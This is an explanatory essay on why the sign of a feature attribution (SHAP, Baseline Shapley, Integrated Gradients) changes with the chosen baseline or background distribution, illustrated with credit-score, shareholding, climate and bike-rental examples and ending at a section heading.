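# Why the sign of a feature attribution depends on the comparison, and whether it records contrastive reasons

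## What the sign of an attribution says

Feature attribution methods are used to explain what a predictive model did on one case. They give each input feature a number, called its attribution, that represents the feature's contribution to the model's output. A lender might use attributions to tell an applicant which parts of an application raised a credit score, shown by a positive sign, and which parts lowered it, shown by a negative sign.

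Suppose a score adds 2 points for every $10,000 of income, and an applicant earns $50,000. Compared with someone who earns $40,000, the applicant's income contributes +2 points. Compared with someone who earns $70,000, it contributes −4. The income counts in the applicant's favour in the first comparison and against them in the second, although the scoring rule and the applicant are the same in both.

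*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) gives the standard interpretation, in which the size of an attribution reflects how much a feature influences the prediction and the sign gives the direction of that influence. This interpretation assumes a fixed set of reference cases. If the reference cases vary, the sign can change too, and it is then unclear what a plus or a minus means about the applicant.

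### Baselines, completeness and value functions

The model output f(x) is a single number for the case x, such as a credit score or a predicted probability of default. A model that chooses among several classes produces one score per class, so anyone who wants an explanation has to pick which score to explain.

A baseline, or reference point, is a single input with which the method compares the explained case. The $40,000 earner is a baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual choices: a row of zeros, the population average, a real case from the data, or something built for the purpose, such as a blurred copy of a photograph. A baseline can also be implicit. The obvious way to credit income in the example is to multiply 2 points by 5 and report +10. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022)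 points out that this multiplication hides a comparison with zero, here an applicant with no income. If the baseline also earns $50,000, income gets an attribution of exactly 0. The same salary can therefore get +10, +2, 0 or −4, depending on the baseline.

Many methods instead average the comparison over a population of reference inputs, called a background distribution. If half the background population earns $40,000 and half earns $70,000, the applicant's income contributes −1, the average of +2 and −4.

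Most of these methods aim for completeness. The attributions must sum to the output for the case minus the output for the comparison:

φ1 + φ2 + … + φd = f(x) − f(x′)

Here φi is the attribution of feature i, d is the number of features and x′ is the baseline. With a background distribution, the average output over that distribution replaces f(x′). The right-hand side is the difference between two outputs, and the method divides this difference, rather than the applicant's score, among the features. So if the applicant scores below the baseline, at least one attribution must be negative, even if the application looks strong to a loan officer.

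With a single feature, subtraction is enough. With two or more, the method requires an output for cases where only some of the applicant's features count, and the model cannot produce one directly because it cannot run with the income field missing. The value function therefore assigns an output v(S) to each set S of features treated as present. An interventional value function fills in the absent features from the baseline or background distribution, whatever the present features are. An observational one averages the model's output over the values the absent features tend to take given the present ones.

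### The Shapley value for two features

The most widely used rule for sharing out the difference comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. Chen and colleagues explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Each employee is paid the amount by which profit rises when that person joins a group already at work, averaged over the possible groups with the proper weights. This is the same as averaging over all the orders in which the employees could arrive. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the idea to a broad class of attribution methods under the name SHAP.

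For two features, the Shapley value of the first is

φ1 = ½[v(1) − v(∅)] + ½[v(1,2) − v(2)]

The term v(∅) is the output when neither of the applicant's features is present, which with a single baseline is the baseline's own score. The terms v(1) and v(2) are the outputs with only feature 1 or only feature 2 taken from the applicant, and v(1,2) is the output with both, which is the applicant's actual score. The first bracket is the change in output when feature 1 enters first, and the second is the change when it enters after feature 2. Each of these two orders gets a weight of one half. Swapping the labels 1 and 2 gives the formula for φ2. The two formulas add up to v(1,2) − v(∅), as completeness requires.

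Suppose the score also subtracts 3 points for a missed payment, and the applicant has missed one. Both baselines have no missed payments. In the formula, income is feature 1 and the missed payment is feature 2.

| Taken from the applicant | Baseline income $40,000 | Baseline income $70,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, v(∅) | 8 | 14 |
| Income only, v(1) | 10 | 10 |
| Missed payment only, v(2) | 5 | 11 |
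| Both, v(1,2) | 7 | 7 |
| Attribution of income, φ1 | +2 | −4 |
| Attribution of missed payment, φ2 | −3 | −3 |
| Sum of attributions | −1 | −7 |

Against the $40,000 baseline, income raises the score by 2 whether it enters first (from 8 to 10) or second (from 5 to 7). The order makes no difference because this score is a sum of separate parts. Averaging over orders matters once features interact. Sarpong and Commey use a minimal example, the model f = x1·x2 with both inputs equal to 1. Against a baseline of (0, 0), the product stays 0 until both inputs are 1. Each input therefore adds 0 if it enters first and 1 if it enters second, which averages ½. Against a baseline of (1, 0), the first input is already 1, so it gets 0 and the second gets 1. Sarpong and Commey regard both answers as valid relative to their baselines, since the two calculations make different comparisons.

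Lundberg and Lee showed that only one solution in their class, the Shapley value, has a certain set of desirable properties. This theorem gave the Shapley value its reputation as the one correct attribution, but it assumes that a value function has already been chosen, so it can't determine which value function or baseline to use. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) compared several methods based on this uniqueness result and found that they gave significantly different attributions for the same input, even when computed exactly. Approximation can also change the sign, because software usually estimates Shapley values from a sample of reference cases, and an attribution near zero can be positive in one sample and negative in the next. A larger sample fixes that kind of reversal, but not the one in the table, where every number is exact.

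### Three kinds of reason

The word "reason" can mean at least three things. A list of signed attributions looks like a list of reasons for and against, and an applicant who receives one will probably read it that way.

A normative reason justifies a choice. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), a finance minister is considering a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity favours introducing it, whether or not the minister cares. A motivating reason is the consideration the chooser acted on. A corrupt minister may introduce the tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, but that does not justify the tax. An explanatory reason makes sense of the choice to someone asking why it happened, even if the chooser never thought of it. In an example from Alvarez's *How many kinds of reasons?* (2009),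 Fred gives a lot of money to charity because he is generous. His generosity explains the giving, but it is not the consideration he acts on. Alvarez thinks these are roles and that one fact can fill several of them. The fact that Jess has an operation tomorrow is a reason for her to fast, and it also explains to a friend why she is turning down dinner.

Attributions cannot measure whether a model should use a feature, because the calculation only divides up the model's output. Merrick and Taly's toy model recommends hiring an applicant as a furniture mover if and only if the applicant is a man. Nine in ten of their imagined applicants are men, so the average output is 0.9, and the output for a man is 1. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, attributes the whole difference of +0.10 to being male and 0 to being good at lifting. The plus sign correctly describes how being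 male affects the model's output, but that effect is not a good reason to hire a man.

Whether attributions could measure motivating reasons is disputed. Baum and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that decision-support systems should explain their recommendations by such reasons. They imagine a personnel manager, Herbert, who puts a candidate in his top three while the hiring system leaves her out. The system may be biased, or it may have learned that people with her excellent qualifications soon leave for better jobs, and so count against her the same qualifications that Herbert favours. Herbert cannot tell which without access to the system's reasons. Baum and colleagues use "motivating reason" loosely here, to mean information that plays a certain role in determining the output, with no awareness required. Zerilli, in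 *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, also defends explaining automated decisions in the everyday vocabulary of reasons.

Graff rejects both proposals in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025). On one family of views, acting for a reason involves taking something to count in favour of the act, and Graff finds it unclear how a black-box model's internal states could amount to that. On the other, a reason explanation must show the decision in a good light from the decision-maker's own perspective, which requires a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs. Graff thinks these methods are better described as offering causal explanations.

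Attributions can most plausibly fill the explanatory role, since neither side of that dispute denies that they may help explain an output. But Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and that these become causal only under further assumptions about how the data arose. An attribution of +2 to income helps account for the gap between two scores, but it does not predict what a pay rise would do for the applicant.

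### "Why this rather than that?"

Whether an explanation is good depends on what the person asking already takes for granted. When Alvarez's tulips died in April, one explanation was that the spring was unusually cold, and another was that nobody brought them indoors. Alvarez notes that either may be appropriate, depending on what the listener knows. A question of the form "why this rather than that?" makes some of this background explicit. The "that" is called the foil. Merrick and Taly, drawing on research in cognitive psychology, hold that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one, and they read attributions in the same way. If grading software gives an essay a B+, they would compare it with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all the essays.

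Reasons for choosing can take the same form. A train's low fare may be a reason to take the train rather than fly, but not a reason to take it rather than an even cheaper coach. A contrastive reason is a consideration that favours an option only relative to stated alternatives, and some philosophers, called contrastivists, think all reasons are contrastive. The income example is similar, but not identical. The traveller compares the train with other options, first a flight and then a coach, whereas the income example compares the applicant with another applicant. The lender's options are to refuse or approve the same applicant, and comparing those is different from comparing the applicant with someone richer.

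### Two readings of a changing sign

On one reading, the changing sign is a defect. The applicant wants to know whether income counted for or against them, and the answer depends on a setting that may be just a software default. Chen and colleagues call the choice of baseline "somewhat arbitrary" and say it heavily influences the attributions. They add that the criteria for choosing can be unclear and that a neutral baseline may not exist. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that tabular data, the usual form of a credit file, rarely have a neutral reference point, so choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally shift the result.

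The other reading is that the changing sign records a real contrast. An income of $50,000 counts in an applicant's favour compared with $40,000 and against the applicant compared with $70,000, and a method that gave both comparisons the same sign would omit that difference. Merrick and Taly therefore want the person asking for the explanation to choose the reference cases deliberately, whereas existing methods treat them as an implementation detail. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which concerns models of physical processes such as heat flow, similarly recommends reporting the baseline with the attribution, because changing the baseline changes the question being answered.

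A change in sign is consistent with both readings. To establish a defect, a critic would have to show that the change comes from something irrelevant to the user's question, such as a default setting or an arbitrary coding of the data. A defender of the contrast reading would have to state, for each comparison, a question in ordinary words that somebody might want answered, and then show that the signs behave like reasons for one option over another. The right reading may also differ between cases, because the sign can change with the baseline, the background distribution, the value function or the rejected output.

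## How a single baseline fixes the sign

The income example is a case of a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results:

f(x) = β0 + β1x1 + … + βdxd

Here βi is the coefficient of feature i and β0 is a constant. Let b be the baseline and bi its value for feature i. Moving feature i from bi to xi changes the output by βi(xi − bi). The order in which features enter makes no difference to a sum of separate terms, so the Shapley value is

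φi = βi(xi − bi)

If βi is positive, the attribution is positive for every baseline value below xi, zero at xi, and negative for every value above it. A negative βi reverses these signs. For a given model and case, the sign flips exactly when the feature's baseline value crosses xi, and the baseline values of the other features don't affect it. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(b) because β0 appears in both outputs and cancels.

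This rule can fail when the model is curved. If the output is the square of a single feature and the case is x = 1, a baseline of 0 gives an attribution of 1 − 0 = +1 and a baseline of −2 gives 1 − 4 = −3, although both baselines lie below the case.

### When features interact

It can also fail when the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The product f = x1·x2 again serves as the simplest example. An investor's profit has this form if x1 is the number of shares the investor holds and x2 is the change in the share price in dollars. The four outputs that the Shapley formula needs are v(∅) = b1b2, v(1) = x1b2, v(2) = b1x2 and v(1,2) = x1x2. Putting them into the formula for two features gives

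φ1 = ½(x1b2 − b1b2) + ½(x1x2 − b1x2) = ½(x1 − b1)(x2 + b2)

The same steps give φ2 = ½(x2 − b2)(x1 + b1). In φ1, the factor (x1 − b1) compares the case with the baseline on feature 1. The factor (x2 + b2) depends only on feature 2 and can be negative.

An investor holds one share, and its price rose by $1, so x = (1, 1). The table compares this investor with two others who hold no shares. For one of them the price did not change, and for the other it fell by $3.

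| | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (0, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature from the case, v(∅) | 0 | 0 |
| Shareholding only, v(1) | 0 | −3 |
| Price change only, v(2) | 0 | 0 |
| Both, v(1,2) | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution of shareholding, φ1 | +½ | −1 |
| Attribution of price change, φ2 | +½ | +2 |
| Sum of attributions | 1 | 1 |

Both comparisons set one share against none, so the sign of the shareholding's attribution flips because the baseline price change differs. With the second baseline, adding the share before updating the price change to its actual value produces a $3 loss, and adding it afterward produces a $1 gain. The attribution is the average of the two, −1. It is zero when the baseline price change, b2, is −1, and negative when b2 is lower.

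Completeness holds in both cases, since ½ + ½ = 1 and −1 + 2 = 1. The amount to explain is also the same, because someone without shares makes no profit whatever the price does, so a user would not notice the reversal by checking the sum. At the price change that occurred, holding the share added $1 to this investor's profit, so it would be wrong to take the minus sign to mean that holding it reduced the profit.

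A flip of this kind requires a model in which raising a feature increases the output in some settings and decreases it in others. If raising feature 1 never lowers the output, whatever the other features' values, every step from b1 up to x1 raises the output or leaves it unchanged. The average of these changes cannot be negative, so only a change in feature 1's own baseline can reverse the attribution's sign.

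### From the baseline to the case

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call the calculation in the table Baseline Shapley. For a model with d features it works as follows:

1. For every set S of features, build a hybrid input that takes the features in S from the case and the rest from the baseline. Run the model on it to get v(S).
2. For feature i and every set S that does not contain it, calculate v(S with i) − v(S).
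3. Average these differences, giving each the weight |S|!(d − |S| − 1)!/d!. This is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The number of hybrids doubles with each added feature and passes a million at 20 features, so software usually samples them or uses the structure of a particular kind of model.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, moves all the features together instead of switching them one at a time. It needs a model with gradients, such as a neural network. The gradient for feature i is the rate at which the output changes when that feature alone rises slightly. The method draws a straight line from the baseline to the case, averages the gradient along the line, and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature has travelled:

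IGi = (xi − bi) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (b + α(x − b)) dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case. According to Sarpong and Commey, software replaces the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 points. Completeness holds because each small change in output along the line is the sum of the changes due to the separate features.

The method averages gradients because the gradient at the case alone can be misleading. Sarpong and Commey give the example f = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises steeply and then levels off. Between a baseline of 0 and a case of 1, the output rises by about 0.993, but the gradient at the case is only 0.034. Someone who looked only at that gradient would conclude that the feature hardly matters. The average gradient along the line from baseline to case equals the full rise of about 0.993.

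In the share example, the gradient for feature 1 is x2. Along the line from (0, −3) to (1, 1), x2 rises from −3 to 1 and averages −1, so Integrated Gradients also gives the shareholding an attribution of −1. The two methods have the same formula for a product of two features, so the reversal is not specific to averaging over orders.

For other models the methods differ. Sundararajan and Najmi take the cube of x1 + x2 at (5, 1), with a baseline of zeros. Integrated Gradients divides the total of 216 into 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs, and Baseline Shapley divides it into 170 and 46. Even the signs can differ, as they do for f = x1(3x2² − 2) with the case (1, 1) and the baseline (0, −1). Baseline Shapley evaluates the bracket only at x2 = −1 and x2 = 1, where it equals 1, and gives feature 1 an attribution of +1. Integrated Gradients averages the bracket along the straight line from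 the baseline to the case, which includes values of x2 near 0, where the bracket falls as low as −2. The average is −1, so feature 1 gets an attribution of −1. The user therefore has to choose both a baseline and a way of getting from it to the case before the sign is fixed.

### What the uniqueness theorem leaves open

Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness result assumes a value function. Sundararajan and Najmi prove a version that also determines the value function, because it states its conditions in terms of the model itself. A feature that the model ignores must get zero. A feature's attribution for the sum of two models must be the sum of its attributions for each model. Two features that play the same role in the model, and have equal values in the case and equal values in the baseline, must get equal attributions. If raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it in the case must not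 lower its attribution. Changing a feature's units or zero point must not change the attributions. Baseline Shapley is the only method that meets all of these conditions and some technical ones.

If proportionality replaces the condition about raising a feature, Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies all the conditions. Proportionality requires that when a model depends only on the sum of its inputs and the baseline is zero, the attributions are proportional to the inputs, as are the attributions of 180 and 36 in the cube example.

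Both theorems still take the baseline as given. In the share example, the unique Baseline Shapley answer is (½, ½) for one baseline and (−1, 2) for the other. The conditions don't determine whether the baseline should be a flat market or a falling one.

Sundararajan and Najmi treat the choice of baseline as part of the context of the explanation. For a refused loan applicant, they suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on features that nobody can change, such as age. Those features then get zero attribution, and the whole difference in the model's output is attributed to features the applicant could change, such as finishing high school. Age gets zero because the applicant and the baseline are the same age, so the model may still use age. Sundararajan and Najmi concede that choosing a baseline and keeping its effect in mind puts an extra burden on the user.

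### When zero changes its meaning

Many programs avoid choosing a baseline by setting every value to zero. Chen and colleagues show the problem with this using a linear model that takes height, weight and gender as inputs. They use an all-zeros baseline to explain the model's prediction for one man. The model makes the same predictions whether the data code male as 0 or 1, but the attribution to his gender changes. Coding male as 0 gives an attribution of 0, which suggests that being male has no effect. Coding it as 1 gives −10, which suggests that being male lowers the prediction.

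Suppose a model contains the term −10m, where m is 1 for men and 0 for women. If we recode the feature as w = 1 − m, which is 1 for women and 0 for men, the term becomes −10 + 10w, so the model's constant falls by 10 and the coefficient becomes +10. With a baseline of zero, a man's attribution is −10(1 − 0) = −10 in the first coding and 10(0 − 0) = 0 in the second. The attributions differ because a baseline of zero compares him with a woman in the first coding and with another man in the second.

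The user asked for the same thing twice, and the comparison changed because someone had labelled the data differently, so the change is an artefact. We could defend both numbers as correct answers to different questions if someone had decided to change the comparison, as a person does when they pick a poorer or a richer applicant as the baseline.

One can tell the two situations apart by describing the baseline in words and translating that description into each coding. If the baseline is a woman, it is m = 0 in the first coding and w = 1 in the second. The man's attribution is then −10(1 − 0) = −10 in the first and 10(0 − 1) = −10 in the second. This is affine scale invariance, the condition about units and zero points in Sundararajan and Najmi's theorem. Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients both satisfy it, provided that the user recodes the baseline along with the model and the case.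 The all-zeros rule keeps the baseline at zero whatever the coding, so the baseline is a woman in the first coding and a man in the second.

The same mistake can reverse a sign. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate their condition with temperature, which should get the same attribution in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Suppose a model adds 1 point per degree Celsius and the day is at −5 °C, which is 23 °F. With a baseline of zero, the attribution is −5 in Celsius. In Fahrenheit the coefficient is 5/9 and the attribution is about +12.8, because the day is colder than 0 °C but warmer than 0 °F.

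Routine data preparation can also change what a zero baseline means. Programmers often standardise inputs by subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its spread. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that zero then stands for the average state. Two teams can therefore both report a zero baseline but mean different things by it.

### The search for a neutral baseline

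A baseline that represented the absence of information would be easier to justify than the others. With that baseline, a plus sign would mean that a feature raised the output compared with knowing nothing about the case.

The usual baseline for photographs is a black image, in which every pixel is zero. Higgs and colleagues note that this is a natural reference where dark pixels are uninformative background. But dark pixels can also belong to the object that the model recognises. A black pixel matches the baseline and so gets zero attribution, even if the model relies on it. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem for features that record whether something is present. With a baseline of zeros, anything absent gets no attribution, so a clean payment record coded as zero missed payments could never count in an applicant's favour.

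The mean avoids the recoding problem. If half the people in the data are men, the man in the example gets −5 under either coding. But Chen and colleagues object that the average of male and female is a value no one in the data has. For images, the mean also gives too little credit to regions that resemble it. According to Sarpong and Commey, the mean of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, is a uniform grey, so replacing black with the mean makes the method miss grey regions instead of black ones.

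Izzo and colleagues define neutrality by the model's output rather than its inputs. If a lender refuses everyone with a predicted probability of default above 0.5, then 0.5 is the neutral output, and the baseline should be an input that produces it. With two or more continuous features, there are infinitely many such inputs, so they add a second requirement, which they call fairness. They start with an applicant who has, for every feature, the value that most lowers the output. They then shift all the features together, percentile by percentile, towards the values that raise the output, and use the applicant at which it reaches the threshold as the baseline.

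They prove that such a baseline exists for the simplest neural network, which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a single curve. In that model, a feature gets a plus if its value pushes the output higher than a borderline applicant's value for that feature would, where the borderline applicant stands at the same percentile, in this sense, on every feature. For deeper networks, the procedure yields several baselines, and the computation needed to find them grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

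Izzo and colleagues tested the idea on 100 artificial datasets and on records of credit card defaults. Their baseline was the only one for which the model's confidence always declined steadily to zero as they removed features. This partly follows from the design, since a prediction of 0.5 by definition expresses no confidence either way. They also replaced the highest-ranked features with averages, retrained the model and measured how much performance it lost. In this test, their baseline did best on the credit card data, but sampling baselines from the data did best on the artificial datasets.

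The fairness requirement does more than the neutral output to determine the signs of the attributions, because requiring a neutral output fixes only their sum. In the share example, both baselines produce a profit of zero. If zero is the neutral output, both are neutral, yet one gives the shareholding +½ and the other −1. Likewise, for the linear model f = x1 + x2 and the case (1, 1), the baselines (0, 0) and (2, −2) both produce 0, but the first gives feature 1 an attribution of +1 and the second gives it −1.

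For image classifiers, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) take the search further in *FRInGe*. Their reference is a prediction that gives every class the same probability, which they take to express "no information". The method finds the shortest path from the model's prediction for the photograph to this uniform prediction, using a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. It then alters the photograph in small steps so that the predictions roughly follow this path, and adds up the gradients along the way as Integrated Gradients does. The user no longer has to choose a baseline image.

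The route still ends at an image, and the attributions explain the difference between the model's score for the original photograph and its score for that final image. Martino and Tschiatschek acknowledge that the prediction for the final image may not match the uniform target, and that the route depends on how the input is represented and on settings that keep the steps small and smooth. Instead of a uniform prediction, the same method can target a prediction that favours a chosen alternative class, or a tie between two classes. A user who wants a particular contrast has reason to prefer one of these targets to a neutral reference.

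### How much baselines still matter

The choice of baseline still matters with the newer methods. Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six image models. One score measured how well the sizes of the attributions match changes in the model's confidence as parts of the picture are restored. FRInGe had the highest average score on five of the six models. On ResNet-18, it scored 0.597 and ordinary Integrated Gradients scored 0.443. On tests of how well attributions rank the pixels, a method that follows a path of blurred images scored highest of the ten other methods. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that it may have benefited because these tests remove information by blurring. A test that removes features in a particular way can favour methods that represent missing features in the same way.

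*OperatorSHAP* provides a clearer example from models of physical processes. In a model of heat flow, setting part of the input to zero means that there is no heat there. In a model of Darcy flow, the movement of fluid through a porous material, the input is permeability, so a zero blocks the fluid. Another option is to use the sample's average permeability as the baseline. On a grid of 1,024 points, the method's attributions scored 0.950 with the zero baseline and 0.985 with the mean, on a measure of faithfulness to the model where 1 is perfect. Yet the attribution maps were very different for the one sample shown under both baselines. Each baseline had its own reference attributions in this test, so a high score means that the method carried out its comparison well, but it doesn't help a user choose which comparison to make.

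Higgs and colleagues trained a neural network to forecast the state of the Lorenz-63 system a short time ahead. The system is a chaotic model of a simplified fluid, and weather scientists often use it as a test case. It consists of only three equations, which Higgs and colleagues used to calculate what the attributions should be. In its own coordinates, the system never visits the all-zeros state, so an attribution with a zero baseline explains how the forecast differs from the forecast for an impossible state.

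The study compared two families of attribution methods. In one, the formula fixes the baseline. For example, multiplying each input by its gradient implicitly compares the input with zero. In the other, which includes Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, the user chooses the baseline. Each family's signs matched those of the physical reference built for it in 90 to 100% of the comparisons, but matched those of the reference built for the other family in only 65 to 76%. Not all of this gap comes from the baseline, because the two families also use different formulas. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values gave similar results when both used the mean state as the baseline.

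Higgs and colleagues also describe a 2023 climate experiment by Mamalakis and colleagues in which the baseline varied. A network estimated a year's average global temperature from a map of that year's temperatures. With a baseline of zero, the attributions explain why the estimate for 2022 was 15.4 °C rather than 0 °C, and they are spread broadly over the tropics and subtropics. With the average map for 1850–1880, they explain why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and they highlight land and mid-latitude oceans. With a map for 2025, they explain why 2022 was 0.3 °C cooler than 2025. By completeness, the attributions for 2022 must have a positive sum in the first two comparisons and a negative sum in the third. A climate scientist might ask any of these three questions, and answering them accurately requires the sum to change sign.

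### Reporting the baseline

In their 2026 taxonomy, Sarpong and Commey classify attribution methods by the assumptions behind them. They propose that dependence on the baseline is a failure only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present their attributions as the canonical ones. Otherwise, they call it "the correct behaviour". They also offer a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions.

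| Part of the checklist | What a study should state |
|---|---|
| The question | The model and the output explained; what counts as a feature and how the results are displayed; the baseline or background distribution |
| The method | The value function; the path or sampling design; which mathematical conditions the method meets; the approximation and its uncertainty |
| The evidence | Checks that the attributions respond to the model or the data; measures of faithfulness and stability; known problems that apply |

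Sarpong and Commey present their checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard. Several of its items bear directly on the sign. One covers whether the study shows signed attributions or only their sizes, because a chart of sizes hides any reversal of sign. Another covers the output being explained, because the sign refers to whichever score the method explains.

Their test works well for the climate maps, where a reader who knows the baseline can state the question. It is too lenient for the recoded gender variable. A study could pass by reporting its baseline as "all zeros" and not claiming that it is canonical, but readers still could not tell whether the man had been compared with a woman or with another man. The report would have to translate the units and codes and describe what the baseline represents in the world. For Chen and colleagues' model, that description would also show that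 the baseline is a person with no height and no weight.

When no single case is a better baseline than the others, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest using a background distribution instead.

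## Averaging over a background distribution

Using a background distribution, usually rows of the training data, avoids having to justify one particular baseline. It can also correct a problem with all-black baselines. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, trained a network to classify small photographs and found that a baseline of zeros produced low attributions for the darker regions. When they used 1,000 random references instead, dark regions that plausibly mattered received attributions too. However, each attribution is then an average over many comparisons, which may have opposite signs.

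### The averaging theorem

Merrick and Taly proved that the attribution against a background distribution is the average of the attributions against each reference in it. The proof is short. Take an interventional value function, and let v_r(S) be the model's output when the features in S come from the case and the rest come from the reference r. With a background distribution D, the value function is the average of these outputs:

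v_D(S) = average of v_r(S) over the references r in D

The Shapley value is a weighted sum of the values v(S), and the weights are the same for every reference. We can therefore average the outputs and then apply the Shapley formula, or apply the formula to each reference and then average the results. Both give the same answer:

φi(D) = average of φi(r) over the references r in D

Chen, Lundberg and Lee proved the same result in the same year.

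The example of the imaginary moving company is simple enough to check by hand. In a second version of the model, the company hires only men who are good at lifting. The applicant is a man who is good at lifting, so the output is 1.

| Reference applicant | Share of applicants | Attribution of being male | Attribution of lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, not a good lifter | 10% | ½ | ½ |
| Man, not a good lifter | 40% | 0 | 1 |
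| Man, good lifter | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The last row matches the attributions that Merrick and Taly report for KernelSHAP. The model requires both features, but lifting gets nine times as much attribution as being male because most of the references are already men. IME, an older Shapley-based method, gives equal weight to all four combinations of the features, including women who are good lifters, although this population has none, so both features get 0.375. The two methods make the same individual comparisons but weight them differently.

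The theorem does not cover observational value functions, because there the references that count depend on which features are present.

### Average attributions and average references

Early versions of DeepSHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values for neural networks, averaged the reference inputs and used the result as a single baseline. Chen, Lundberg and Lee corrected this because the theorem requires averaging the attributions instead. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) notes that the two procedures agree for linear models. For these models, the average of βi(xi − ri) over the references is βi times the difference between xi and the average reference value.

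When features interact, the shortcut can reverse the sign of an attribution. For example, the investor from before, who holds one share whose price rose by $1, might be compared with a background of two other investors.

| Reference | Attribution of shareholding | Attribution of price change |
|---|---|---|
| No shares, price fell by $2 | −½ | +1½ |
| One share, price rose by $2 | 0 | −1 |
| Average of the two attributions | −¼ | +¼ |
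| Average investor: half a share, no price change | +¼ | +¾ |

The shareholding gets −¼ by the correct procedure and +¼ by the shortcut. In this background, the investor with more shares also saw the better price change, and averaging the inputs discards that pattern. The averaging also changes the total to be explained. The two references made an average profit of $1, the same as the case, so the correct attributions sum to zero. A hypothetical investor with the average inputs would have made nothing, so the shortcut's attributions sum to $1.

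### How opposite signs cancel

In the linear credit score, income gets a plus if the applicant earns more than the background's average and a minus if they earn less. Let p be the share of references who earn $40,000, and let the rest earn $70,000. The applicant with $50,000 gets +2 against the first group and −4 against the second, so the average is

2p − 4(1 − p) = 6p − 4

This average is negative when p is below two-thirds and positive when it is above. A lender could reverse the sign by adding lower earners to the background data, without changing the model, the applicant or any single comparison. At exactly two-thirds the attribution is 0, even though the model uses income. Merrick and Taly prove that a feature the model ignores gets 0 against every reference, whereas here no comparison gives 0. A reader who sees only the average cannot tell whether the model ignores income or the positive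 and negative comparisons cancel out.

Merrick and Taly found the same effect in models trained on real data. One model predicts hourly bike-share rentals from the hour of day, the temperature, the humidity, the season and whether it is a working day. They trained it on data from 2011, drew ten hours at random from 2012, and chose one with a prediction near the middle of the range. For that hour, 9 p.m. on 8 May 2012, the model predicted 210 rentals, compared with an average prediction of 151. Temperature had an average attribution of +47. Hour of day averaged only +3, even though it had the largest attribution of the five features, ignoring signs, in over 60% of the comparisons with single references.

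To summarise these comparisons better, they used k-means, an algorithm that sorts items into a chosen number of groups, to put references with similar attributions into five clusters.

| Share of references | Average predicted rentals | Attribution of hour |
|---|---|---|
| 12.9% | 309 | −86 |
| 27.6% | 28 | +140 |
| 10.5% | 375 | −247 |
| 32.5% | 131 | +31 |
| 16.5% | 128 | −57 |

The average of the clusters' attributions, weighted by cluster size, is about +2, which agrees with the overall +3 within its uncertainty. The cluster with 28 predicted rentals presumably contains many night hours, and the one with 375 presumably contains the busiest times of day. The 9 p.m. hour raises the prediction compared with the first cluster and lowers it compared with the second.

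Their income model estimates the probability that an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. They picked a person with a very high education level but a low predicted probability, and looked for the features that had lowered it. Education's average attribution was −0.01.

| Share of references | Average predicted probability | Attribution of education |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.15 |
| 55.3% | 0.04 | 0.00 |
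| 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.06 |
| 28.0% | 0.31 | +0.08 |
| 2.1% | 0.67 | −0.47 |

Against the smallest cluster, education lowers the prediction more than any other feature does. A highly educated person can get a negative attribution for education if the references have even more education, or if education has a different effect in combination with other features. The difference between +0.08 and −0.47 is not due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals in this table extend at most about 0.01 either side. But the algorithm looks for groups with different attributions, so the method itself produces some of the contrast between clusters, and Merrick and Taly say that they chose the number five arbitrarily. Each figure averages real comparisons, so clustering can't produce a sign that none of them has, but a different number of clusters would give different figures.

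Averaging can hide the effect of rare references. Against the 4.4% cluster, capital gains have an attribution of −0.70, because high capital gains produce extremely high predictions and this person has none. Averaged over all references, the attribution is only −0.03. If the method instead draws reference values uniformly from each feature's range, nearly every reference has capital gains, and the attribution becomes −0.79. The same switch changes the attribution for education from −0.01 to +0.02.

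*VARSHAP* (2025) describes a sign reversal caused by reference points far from the case being explained. Two artificial datasets differed only in how the features determined the outcome for one distant group. SHAP gave a feature a positive attribution with the first dataset and a negative one with the second, although the model's behaviour near the case had not changed. LIME, which fits a simple model to outputs near the case, gave stable results. *VARSHAP* treats the reversal as a fault, arguing that an explanation should change only if the model's local behaviour does. That objection is fair if the user asked how the case differs from its neighbours, but a comparison with the whole population includes the distant group, so a change in that group's outputs can rightly change the attribution.

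### Sampling noise

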